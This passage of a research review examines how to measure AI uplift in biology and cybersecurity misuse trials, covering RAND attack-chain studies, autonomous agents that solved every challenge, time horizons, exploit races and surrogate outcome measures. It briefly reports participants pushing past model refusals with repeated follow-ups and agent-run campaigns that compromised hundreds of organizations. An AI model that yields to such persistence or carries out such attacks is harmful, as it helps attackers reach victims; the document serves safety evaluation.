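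Trials with experts are also harder to run. Researchers would have to recruit whole teams of specialists, and experiments on dangerous topics require more oversight. Success is harder to define as well. A novice can try to follow an established protocol with a known result, but if experts are attempting something new, nobody knows in advance what a good result looks like or how long it should take. The METR author considers such trials feasible and wants researchers to start piloting them now.

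The METR author believes that results from novices carry over to other groups to some extent, because models that score well in one field tend to score well in others. But uplift also depends on the user. Experts may gain less than novices because they already know much of what a model tells them, or more because they can recognize bad advice. The cloning benchmark shows how large the second effect could be. Given ten attempts, GPT-6 Astra produced at least one passing plan for 36 of the 50 protocol tasks. A user who could pick out the passing plan would have one for 72% of the tasks, while a novice who trusted the first answer would have one for only about 27%.

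Some evidence suggests that AI can contribute to skilled laboratory work. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a cloning protocol over several rounds of laboratory tests. The experiment tested the model's ideas but did not measure how much time AI saves scientists in reaching a result.

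How much time AI saves experts will depend on how much of their work is waiting. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six of them spent waiting for cells to grow. If AI halves the other four weeks, the project takes eight weeks, a time savings factor of only 1.25. If AI also prevents a failed attempt that would have meant starting again, it saves a second wait for cells to grow. A laboratory trial with experts would therefore need to record failed attempts as well as hours, because avoiding failures may save more time than working faster.

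## Cybersecurity studies with people and with autonomous agents

Cybersecurity tasks, unlike those in laboratory biology, take place entirely on a computer. Nobody has to wait for cells to grow, and an AI agent can do the work itself instead of advising a person. In 2025, researchers were still testing whether chatbots helped people attack practice systems. By April 2026, agents could pass the same tests with almost no human help, so measuring people's time no longer revealed much about the danger.

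### RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots

AISI commissioned the trial by Aguirre and colleagues to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours for three "attack chains", each a series of challenges that together make up a complete attack.

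Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI, so the completion rates on those chains can't show whether AI was slightly useful or useless. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Most of the trial's estimates of uplift in completion were not statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues say the evidence that novices gain more is limited.

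The relative size of an 18-point gain also depends on the starting point. A rise from 10% to 28% nearly triples the number of successful attackers, while a rise from 60% to 78% increases it by less than a third. Technical participants may have gained less because more of them could complete the easiest chain without AI.

Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither result was statistically significant, so the evidence that AI sped up novices more is even weaker. The figures exclude anyone who worked for eight hours without completing a challenge, so they don't measure AI's effect on all participants.

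### Onboarding uplift

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than an "execution" boost, which would have helped equally at every stage.

The table shows both kinds of uplift in an invented chain of four challenges, where people must complete one to reach the next. Without AI, 40% of people complete the first challenge, and half of those who complete one challenge also complete the next. Onboarding uplift doubles the share who complete the first challenge but doesn't change the success rate at later ones. Execution uplift makes success about 19% more likely at every challenge.

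| Out of 100 people, number who complete | Without AI | With onboarding uplift | With execution uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge 1 | 40 | 80 | 48 |
| Challenge 2 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Challenge 3 | 10 | 20 | 17 |
| Challenge 4 (the whole chain) | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Both kinds of uplift double the number of people who complete the chain, so researchers can't tell them apart from final success alone, but they can by scoring each challenge as a milestone. The distinction matters because onboarding uplift mostly affects people who would otherwise never have started. Aguirre and colleagues advise AI companies to avoid enabling these new attackers, and security teams to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

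Persistence is a problem for any measure based on time saved. Someone who would have given up on an attack after 20 minutes without AI might work for six hours with it and succeed because of the extra time. AI would then have increased this person's working time by a factor of 18.

Safeguards also affected the results. The model refused a request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those people (about a fifth of the AI arm) needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker using a model without safeguards might therefore gain more.

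### Understanding unfamiliar programs

A smaller study examined one skill, reverse engineering, in much more detail. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers use it to look for flaws, and defenders use it to analyse malicious software. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues observed 24 novices and 24 experts for 109 hours in total.

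Each participant analysed two programs of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without. The researchers randomized the order and which program was analysed with AI. The AI was usually GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Participants could read the code but not run it. They stopped when they thought they understood the program, then wrote an explanation, which two researchers graded from 0 to 8.

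The main outcome was the "understanding rate", the grade divided by the minutes taken. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a gain of 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates (P = 0.03). Experts had a small gain that was not statistically significant. Novices with AI did not differ significantly from experts, but a sizeable gap could go undetected in groups of 24.

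Like the points per minute in AISI's workplace trial, this rate can favour quick but incomplete work. This is a serious weakness in security, because an analyst can understand most of a program and still miss the flaw, which may be the only part that matters.

The experts' overall result does not show how much AI changed the way they spent their time. On four functions (self-contained blocks of code) implementing well-known algorithms, experts with AI were much faster. The paper's abstract gives the gain as up to 2.4 times, while the detailed results give it as at least 248% faster, which taken literally means about 3.5 times. On two functions with custom code, experts with AI were at least 314% slower. Basque and colleagues conclude that AI shifted the experts' effort from routine code to unusual code without speeding up the whole job. A study that timed only the well-known algorithms would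 have reported a large time saving.

Counting output would also have been misleading. Analysts add names and comments to a program as they work out what its parts do. Experts averaged 84 of these additions with AI and 54 without it, while novices averaged 67 with AI and 41 without it. People who made more additions by hand tended to understand the program better, but the study found no such relationship for additions made by AI. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to commit to an idea of what the code does, and that AI lets them skip this step.

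Wrong output did the most harm when participants asked the AI to find security flaws. Three people reported a nonexistent flaw that the AI had suggested, and they spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions concerned. People who used this feature more also had lower grades, although those who were already struggling may have been more likely to try it.

A plain-language summary from EURECOM, one of the research institutions involved, overstates how common this problem was by attributing false leads in about 20% of sessions to AI. According to the paper, 20 of the 96 written explanations contained a misunderstanding, but ten of those came from people working without AI, and only the three invented flaws were clearly caused by the AI. Newer models may invent flaws less often, but an analyst who believes an invented flaw is real will still lose time looking for it.

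### Do novices gain the most?

Both studies suggest that AI narrows the gap between novices and more skilled people, but results from a large competition suggest that it widens the gap. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a three-day capture-the-flag contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which teams proved that they had solved a security challenge by finding a hidden piece of text. AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many challenges as human-only teams in the same period. Among elite teams the ratio was as high as 4.1, while less skilled teams did worse with AI.

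The contest was not a randomized trial. Only 120 of the 1,078 teams used AI agents, and the elite teams among them may have been unusually good to begin with. The tools also differed. A chatbot can teach a novice the basics, which an expert already knows. An autonomous agent may benefit someone who can divide up the work and notice when it goes wrong, at least while the agent still needs such direction.

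### When the agent does the work

In RAND's follow-up to the earlier trial, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People with chatbots had almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process stalled.

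RAND published the two studies four weeks apart, in May and June 2026, but they reached very different conclusions. The first found little evidence that AI helped lower-skilled people complete an attack. The second concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. The first trial tested people using 2025 chatbots, and attackers had better tools by the time RAND published it, though the trial itself was not badly run.

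No novices took part in the follow-up, so the claim about them is an inference. Researchers may recognize a stalled process more readily than beginners. But the inference is fairly safe for these challenges, because the instructions required little expertise. It is less safe for real organizations, which may have fixed their known flaws and may notice an attack.

A time savings factor captures little of this change, because so few people finished the harder challenges without an agent. The attacker's own working time captures even less, because who can carry out the attack doesn't depend on whether typing the instructions takes five minutes or ten.

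It is more useful to measure the agent's success rate, the cost of each run, the number of runs needed and the supervision required. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of runs and each run costs $5. An attacker would pay an average of $25 per success, and ten independent runs would have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. A low success rate in a test may therefore be enough for an attacker who can afford repeated runs.

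However, runs are often not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate would be 50%. Ten independent runs with a 50% chance of success would almost guarantee solving a task, but ten GPT-5 runs on each of these tasks would solve only about 67% of them. Researchers therefore need to report results for each task over several runs, not just an overall average.

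How fast an agent seems also depends on how many copies run at once. In its account of hacking competitions that Claude entered in 2025, Anthropic says that Claude and the fastest human team kept pace with each other for about 17 minutes. Claude was fast partly because several copies worked on different challenges, and Anthropic suggests that running one copy for each of the 20 challenges might have been faster still. In the invented example above, ten one-hour runs take ten hours in sequence and one hour in parallel, at the same cost.

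Supervision is harder to express as a number. Three five-minute interventions may be trivial if the supervisor only has to restart a program, but a novice working alone couldn't make them if each requires an expert to spot a subtle mistake. A study should therefore record what the supervisor had to know as well as how long they spent.

Earlier runs can also affect later ones. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same system. In a test, this makes the second model look faster and cheaper than it is unless the researchers reset the system first. Later attackers could benefit in the same way when an organization cleans up only partly after an attack.

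### Time horizons are not time saved

The best-known measure of what agents can do is also given in hours, which makes it easy to confuse with time saved. METR's time horizon uses human working time to grade how difficult a task is. METR calculates it in three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks several times.
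3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is one half.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *k* determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

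In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. That works out to one doubling every three and a half months, compared with a long-run trend of one every six to seven months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the skills models need for AI research were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

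An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works or how much time it saves. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. To see how much time a user might save, suppose an agent with this horizon attempts an eight-hour task. The user spends half an hour on instructions and an hour checking the result, and has to do the whole task by hand in the half of cases where the agent fails. The user's average time is 1.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5 hours, a time savings factor of about 1.5.

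METR explains in its January note that to convert horizons into speedups properly, researchers would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and doing the rest of the work themselves. METR also points out that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Many attackers can accept a much lower rate, because a failed attempt may cost them a few dollars and a successful one is usually obvious. An agent's 50% horizon can therefore be very useful to an attacker even if it is of little use to an employer.

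METR calculates time horizons from the times of people who completed each task. Leaving out those who failed can make a task look shorter than it is, but METR excludes them because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

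Equal ratios of human time also don't correspond to equal steps in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

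The horizon also depends on how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) the model can use. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that applied the method to offensive cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. A cyber time horizon therefore means little without the token budget.

### Races between attackers and defenders

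Speed itself matters when the result depends on who finishes first. Once a software flaw becomes public, attackers try to exploit it before organizations install the patch that fixes it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws.

Attackers already tend to be quicker than defenders. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from the security company Rapid7. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that defenders take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

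How much an attacker gains from a time saving depends on how fast the defender is. Suppose attackers start exploiting a flaw seven days after disclosure, and AI reduces this to one day:

| Time the organization takes to patch | Days exposed if attacks start on day 7 | Days exposed if attacks start on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 | 2 |
| 10 days | 3 | 9 |
| 87 days | 80 | 86 |

AI makes the attackers seven times as fast in every row. The organization that patches in three days is no longer safe, while the one that takes 87 days is exposed for only 7.5% longer. The slow organization has far more to gain from its own time savings. If it patched in 30 days, it would be exposed for 29 days even against the faster attackers. But AI that writes patches sooner won't get it to 30 days if most of the delay comes from testing and installing them.

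Average times can be misleading when attackers are racing to exploit a flaw before defenders fix it. If 99 attackers each need 30 days and one needs four hours, the average is still almost 30 days, but the first attack comes after four hours. Researchers would have to measure the fastest attackers and the slowest defenders, and a trial comparing typical participants may include few of either.

Patching quickly does not help if attackers start before the patch exists. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of it, before the patch was public. Open-source developers often keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it. Schneier also quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who comments that this practice seems incompatible with such rapid discovery.

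Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, give two examples from real attacks. In October, attempts to exploit flaws in the programming language PHP reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix. In an earlier campaign, one operator used a few hundred agents to attack organizations that ran a print-management program. The agents went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in less than four hours, and the campaign eventually compromised 395 organizations. Ezra and Zhang chose striking cases for an investment firm's newsletter, so these examples show what is possible but not what is typical.

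Most flaws never become part of such a race. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives the share in its title and cites a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who believes that AI currently helps people more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. Rapid7's 71% covers only flaws that were exploited and measures how soon exploitation started. If the 1% and the 71% applied to the same set of flaws, attackers would exploit only about seven in every thousand within a week.

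The RAND trials could not measure whether an attacker would finish before being stopped, because nobody was defending the practice systems. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond, although such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. Elapsed time would then matter again, because an agent that needs 50 minutes would succeed if defenders noticed it after an hour but fail if they noticed it after half an hour. Extra runs would also carry a risk, since each failed attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice the agent.

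## Which outcome measures fit which decision

Nearly every number in an uplift study is a proxy for an outcome that would be slower, more expensive or too dangerous to measure directly. Medical researchers have had the same problem for decades, and statisticians have worked out when a proxy is safe to use. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, by Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), cites estimates that 20% to 78% of medical trials use a proxy as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

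### When a proxy can replace the outcome

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice set a strict standard. A measure counts as a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a later review, gives the formal conditions. In an AI trial they amount to the following:

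1. The proxy predicts the outcome. For example, people who finish sooner tend to do more valuable work.
2. The proxy captures the whole effect of AI. Among people with the same finishing time, those with AI and those without it do equally well.
3. If AI changes the proxy, it also changes the outcome.

A proxy can predict an outcome and still be a poor guide to whether a treatment improves it, as doctors learned from two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide. Heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats. A trial then randomly gave 1,498 survivors either one of the drugs or a placebo. It included only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs did well on the proxy. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. *Flecainide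 in Structural Heart Disease* puts the risk of death at 2.5 times as high with the drugs (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case in which a treatment improves the proxy, and a better proxy is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

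Completion time can produce the same paradox. In this invented trial, half of the analysts in each arm are skilled:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled analysts | 30 minutes, 90% correct | 20 minutes, 75% correct |
| Less skilled analysts | 60 minutes, 60% correct | 40 minutes, 50% correct |
| Average | 45 minutes, 75% correct | 30 minutes, 62.5% correct |

In both arms, faster analysts are more often right, because skill makes people both fast and accurate. In the control arm, accuracy is one percentage point higher for each minute less that analysts take. But analysts with AI take 15 minutes less than the control arm, and their accuracy is 62.5% instead of 75%. Extrapolating from the pattern in the control arm would give 90%.

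Skill is a common cause of the proxy and the outcome here. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the statistical model behind Prentice's criteria leaves out such common causes, so a proxy can meet the criteria even if the treatment's effect on the proxy has no causal link to its effect on the outcome. Statisticians have since looked for stronger guarantees, and *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists results going back to 2007, including limits on how many individuals a treatment could be harming while their proxy looks favourable.

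### Does completion time pass?

Any trial that records both time and the final outcome can test whether time captures the whole effect of AI, using a method described in *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025). Researchers predict the final outcome from the time each participant took and what they knew about participants beforehand, then add an indicator for whether the participant had AI. If the indicator still helps to predict the outcome, time has missed part of the effect.

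Completion time would probably fail this test in most trials that also measured quality. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) distinguishes three mistakes a proxy can cause, and each has a counterpart in uplift studies. Researchers can miss a real benefit, as they would have in AISI's workplace trial if they had measured time but not quality. They can see a benefit where there is almost none, as when someone quickly builds an app that nobody needs. They can also mistake harm for benefit, as with the consultants whom GPT-4 made faster but less accurate.

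In misuse studies, most participants may never finish, so they have no completion time to serve as a proxy.

Completion time works best as an outcome measure when the job is fixed in advance, everyone finishes, a reliable check rejects bad work, and the employer mainly cares about labour costs. Under these conditions, time is nearly the outcome itself. Processing a set pile of standard forms might qualify.

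Short-run effects may rarely reverse in the long run. Online platforms such as Netflix and Pinterest face the same problem when they use a one-week experiment to predict behaviour six months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of whom thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the other direction.

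But the exceptions included changes to the quality of content, so AI tools that change quality may be exceptions too. Facebook switched off some quality filters, which mostly affected clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. An employer who measures only a month of work with AI could similarly see faster work but miss the effect of errors that build up slowly.

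### Combining several short-term measures

One remedy is to stop relying on a single proxy. A surrogate index combines several short-term measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues build it from two datasets. The experiment records who received the treatment and their short-term results, but not the long-term outcome. A separate dataset records short-term results and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment. The method has three steps:

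1. In the separate dataset, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term measures.
2. Use the model to predict the long-term outcome of everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average predictions in the two arms.

Suppose a software company wants to predict how many features will still work a year from now. In its past projects, each 10% reduction in hours per job was associated with two more working features, and each 10-point rise in the share of code sent back for revision was associated with three fewer. In a one-month trial, AI cuts hours by 20% but raises the share sent back by 15 points. The predicted effect is four more working features from the reduction in hours and 4.5 fewer from the extra revisions, a net loss of half a feature. If the company ignored revisions and kept the same weight for hours, it would predict a gain of four.

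The index is accurate only under three assumptions. Assignment to the arms must be random, or as good as random. The short-term measures must together capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, which is Prentice's condition again. The relationship between the short-term measures and the outcome must be the same in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. They show that the three assumptions can't be tested together using the two datasets alone.

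Comparability is the assumption most likely to fail in studies of AI. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who knows that clicks on informative advertisements lead to purchases and then uses clicks to judge a clickbait advertisement. Similarly, a company's old projects might show that long, polished reports usually contain careful analysis, but that pattern could disappear once a chatbot writes the reports.

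To check an index, researchers need a dataset that includes the treatment, the short-term measures and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues had such data from a Californian job training programme, which raised employment in Riverside County by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The gain in the first year and a half was 11.7 points, so assuming that the early effect would last nearly doubles the estimate. An index that used data from the same year and a half, and was fitted on 13,725 people in three other places, gave an estimate of 6.1 points. With only the first three months of data, the estimate was 1.1 points, so the short-term period has to be long enough.

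One success does not validate the method for other treatments. Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a library of indexes that have worked across several studies. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on 200 Netflix experiments. Conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from 63 days about 95% of the time, but the index identified only 65% of the changes that had a significant benefit at 63 days. If most changes had no clear effect, the rate of agreement can be high even when the index misses many benefits.

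Sigerson and colleagues report that large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, but that few run enough long experiments to learn a good index. Uplift researchers have far fewer trials of any length, and the tools change before a year of results can be collected. Productivity researchers could start by following participants in existing trials for longer. Misuse researchers can't validate an index against the real outcome, because that outcome is an attack. They can check whether early milestones predict completion of a harmless laboratory sequence, but they have to rely on expert judgment to link that sequence to actual harm.

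### When saved time becomes capability

Saved time can increase what people are able to do, because they can use it to try again. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success by the deadline is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If AI halves the time for each attempt, people can make twice as many before the same deadline:

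| Chance of success per attempt | Two attempts | Four attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 5% | 9.8% | 18.5% | 8.8 points |
| 50% | 75% | 94% | 19 points |

The time savings factor is 2 in every row. It doesn't help people who can't succeed, nearly doubles the success rate of people who seldom succeed, and raises the success rate of people who usually succeed by a quarter.

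The formula also gives the effect of speed when researchers know only the completion rate without AI. If that rate is *S*, and AI multiplies the number of attempts by *f* without improving any of them, the new rate is 1 − (1 − *S*)^*f*. Doubling the number of attempts can add at most 25 percentage points, which happens when *S* is 50%. To raise a completion rate from 5% to 25% by speed alone, AI would have to make people about 5.6 times as fast. A rise that large would therefore suggest that AI had also improved the attempts, unless it had made people several times as fast.

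A completion rate doesn't show whether people made more attempts or had a better chance of succeeding on each one. Two attempts with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance of at least one success, almost the same as four attempts at 5%. Researchers who want to tell these apart have to count the attempts.

Saved time matters most when it makes a first attempt possible. If an attempt takes ten weeks and the deadline is in eight, the chance of success is zero. An AI that shortens the attempt to seven weeks raises that chance to *p*, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. A trial of the same AI with a 20-week deadline might show only a modest benefit, because participants without the AI would also have time for an attempt.

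Real attempts are rarely independent. Some people lack an ability that others have, so the average chance per attempt is misleading. Suppose half of a group has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the other half has none, for an average of 5%. After four attempts each, 17% of the group would have succeeded, which is close to the formula's 18.5%. But after 100 attempts, only 50% would have succeeded instead of the predicted 99%, because the other half has no chance on any attempt.

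Being able to retry faster helps less when the AI repeats the same bad advice. In the Active Site trial, many people with AI used the wrong DNA fragments for cloning, and repeating the attempt faster would not have helped them. Retries help more when people find out why they failed, because they then have a better chance next time.

Failed attempts can also use up money or materials, or attract attention. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure has a 20% chance of getting the attacker caught, doubling the attempts from two to four raises the success rate from 8.8% to 13.9%, and unlimited attempts would raise it to only 21%. With no risk of getting caught, four attempts would succeed 18.5% of the time.

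### Comparing the measures

The table compares eight outcome measures. The sample sizes are rough estimates of what a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the stated difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The figures for time assume that about two-thirds of finishing times lie within a factor of two of the typical time.

| Outcome measure | What it estimates | Main bias | Sample-size cost | Decision it suits |
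|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at fixed quality | Labour needed for a set job | Leaves out people who never reach the standard | Low: about 17 people per arm for a halving, 150 for a 20% saving | Buying a tool, or staffing routine work |
| Completion by a deadline | Share of people who can do the job in that time | Depends on the deadline; counts a near miss as a failure | High if success is rare: about 430 per arm for a rise from 5% to 10% | Whether AI gives more people a dangerous ability |
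| Restricted mean survival time (RMST) | Average time unfinished up to a deadline, counting everyone | Mixes speed with success | Low if most people finish, high if few do | Work where each hour of delay is costly, such as fixing a security flaw |
| Milestones | Where people get stuck and where AI helps | Early progress may not lead to success | Moderate: about 95 per arm for a rise from 40% to 60% | Where to add training or safeguards |
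| Severe-error rate | How often the work fails badly | Graders miss hidden errors | Very high: about 2,300 pieces of work per arm for a rise from 1% to 2% | Using AI in medicine, law or engineering |
| Quality-adjusted output | Graded output per hour | Can reward fast, poor work | Moderate, plus the cost of grading | Work that is useful at any grade, such as brainstorming |
| Value uplift | Value produced when people choose their own tasks | People misjudge value, and some of it appears late | High: weeks of work per person | Investment plans and economic forecasts |
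| Expert-equivalent performance | Whether novices with AI match experts | Depends on the experts' time and tools | High: about 390 per group to show a gap under 10 points when half of each group succeeds | Whether AI can replace scarce expertise |

The measure that is cheapest to collect is a poor choice if it doesn't inform the decision. Measures often work better in pairs. A completion rate combined with milestones shows how many people succeeded and where the rest stopped. Completion time alongside the rate of severe errors shows whether people saved time by skipping checks. Researchers still need to choose one measure in each pair as the primary outcome before the study begins.

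### What practitioners report

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 uplift researchers in July and August 2025. They had approached 53 people, and only one of those who agreed worked for an AI company, so the findings mostly reflect the views of outside researchers.

Several interviewees worried that their tasks might not resemble the real world. A misuse study can test only a few of the many routes to harm, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. A better outcome measure cannot fix this, because even a perfectly measured completion rate describes only the route tested.

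The "with AI" condition can also be hard to interpret. One team noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests under the same name. Such changes mean that early and late participants in a trial lasting months could be using different tools. Participants also know whether they have AI, so those who expect it to help may try harder. An interviewee from an AI company thought that a complete novice might show little uplift now but considerably more after six months of practice.

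That last point makes it unclear what a completion rate should represent. Another interviewee said that researchers often measure how well people use AI today, while decision-makers want to know how well people will use it in the several years after a release. A trial could address this by training one group thoroughly and reporting its results separately.

Poor documentation makes results hard to interpret. For example, a completion rate has no clear meaning unless the report states the deadline. One interviewee asked about published reports on AI models, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

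The interviewees suggested several remedies. AI companies could guarantee access to a fixed version of a model. Researchers could share libraries of tasks and score the steps within each one. Control participants who had secretly used AI could admit it after the trial without penalty. Companies that release a product in stages could randomize who gets it first, which adds little burden because some people have to wait anyway.

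One interviewee also proposed testing a trial's design on AI agents before recruiting people. This may reveal broken instructions, but agents are themselves a proxy for people. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used GPT-4o mini, a small older model, to predict clicks on news headlines. The raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect that changing a headline had on real readers. Some correction methods closed the gap, but they needed data from thousands of earlier experiments with people, and nobody can verify that the correction works for a new kind of treatment.

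Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs. This is sensible if the studies don't share the same flaw. For example, ten trials that all leave out people who never finish the task would produce similar results, which could all be wrong.

### Proposed standards for trials

Kelly and colleagues turn many of these concerns into 33 guidelines. They recommend publishing the analysis plan in advance, reporting harms as well as benefits, and checking how speed trades off against quality. The main analysis should compare participants by the group they were originally assigned to, even if they broke the rules on AI use. The control group should have the same interface without the AI features, so that the effects of a better screen layout aren't attributed to the model.

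The most demanding proposal is from Kelly and colleagues, who want new claims about the effects of AI to meet a P value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, to reduce false alarms. They suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate is available. To have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at that threshold, a trial would need about 170 to 300 people per arm. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 people in total.

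The stricter threshold of 0.005 suits a company that wants to advertise a productivity gain, but it suits a misuse study less well. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a danger at the 0.05 threshold has only about a 50% chance at 0.005. OpenAI's objection to ordinary significance tests in its 2024 biology study applies even more strongly to this stricter threshold. Kelly and colleagues also suggest equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. These tests put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that a model is safe, which seems right when the harm could be severe.

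Medicine has a standard for trials whose main outcome is a proxy, an 11-item checklist by Manyara and colleagues. One item is to tell participants that the main outcome is a proxy, and Manyara and colleagues could not find a published trial that had done so properly. They also encourage researchers to measure the outcome of real interest as a secondary outcome where possible, so that others can later check the proxy. An uplift trial could follow this approach by reporting time savings as a proxy, naming the outcome they stand for and giving evidence for the link.

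Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves studies, and that small teams may struggle with the cost.

### Uplift thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that set thresholds for when a model's abilities would require stronger safeguards. Kelly and colleagues point out that many of these thresholds refer to increasing people's abilities without specifying whether the comparison group already has AI. The choice of comparison group can change whether a model meets a threshold. Suppose 5% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 12% with last year's model and 15% with a new one. The new model triples the success rate compared with the internet alone, but increases it by only a quarter compared with last year's model.

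Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "high" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of May 2025, had a similar threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use such weapons. Time savings alone can't show whether a model meets either threshold, because both concern what novices become able to do. The natural measure is completion by a deadline, but neither document defines how large an increase in completion counts as "meaningful" or "significant".

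Companies have set some numerical thresholds for individual trials, such as Anthropic's limits on score ratios and critical errors in its plan-writing trials. These thresholds are testable, but they apply to written plans, so their usefulness still depends on how well a plan's quality predicts a successful attempt.

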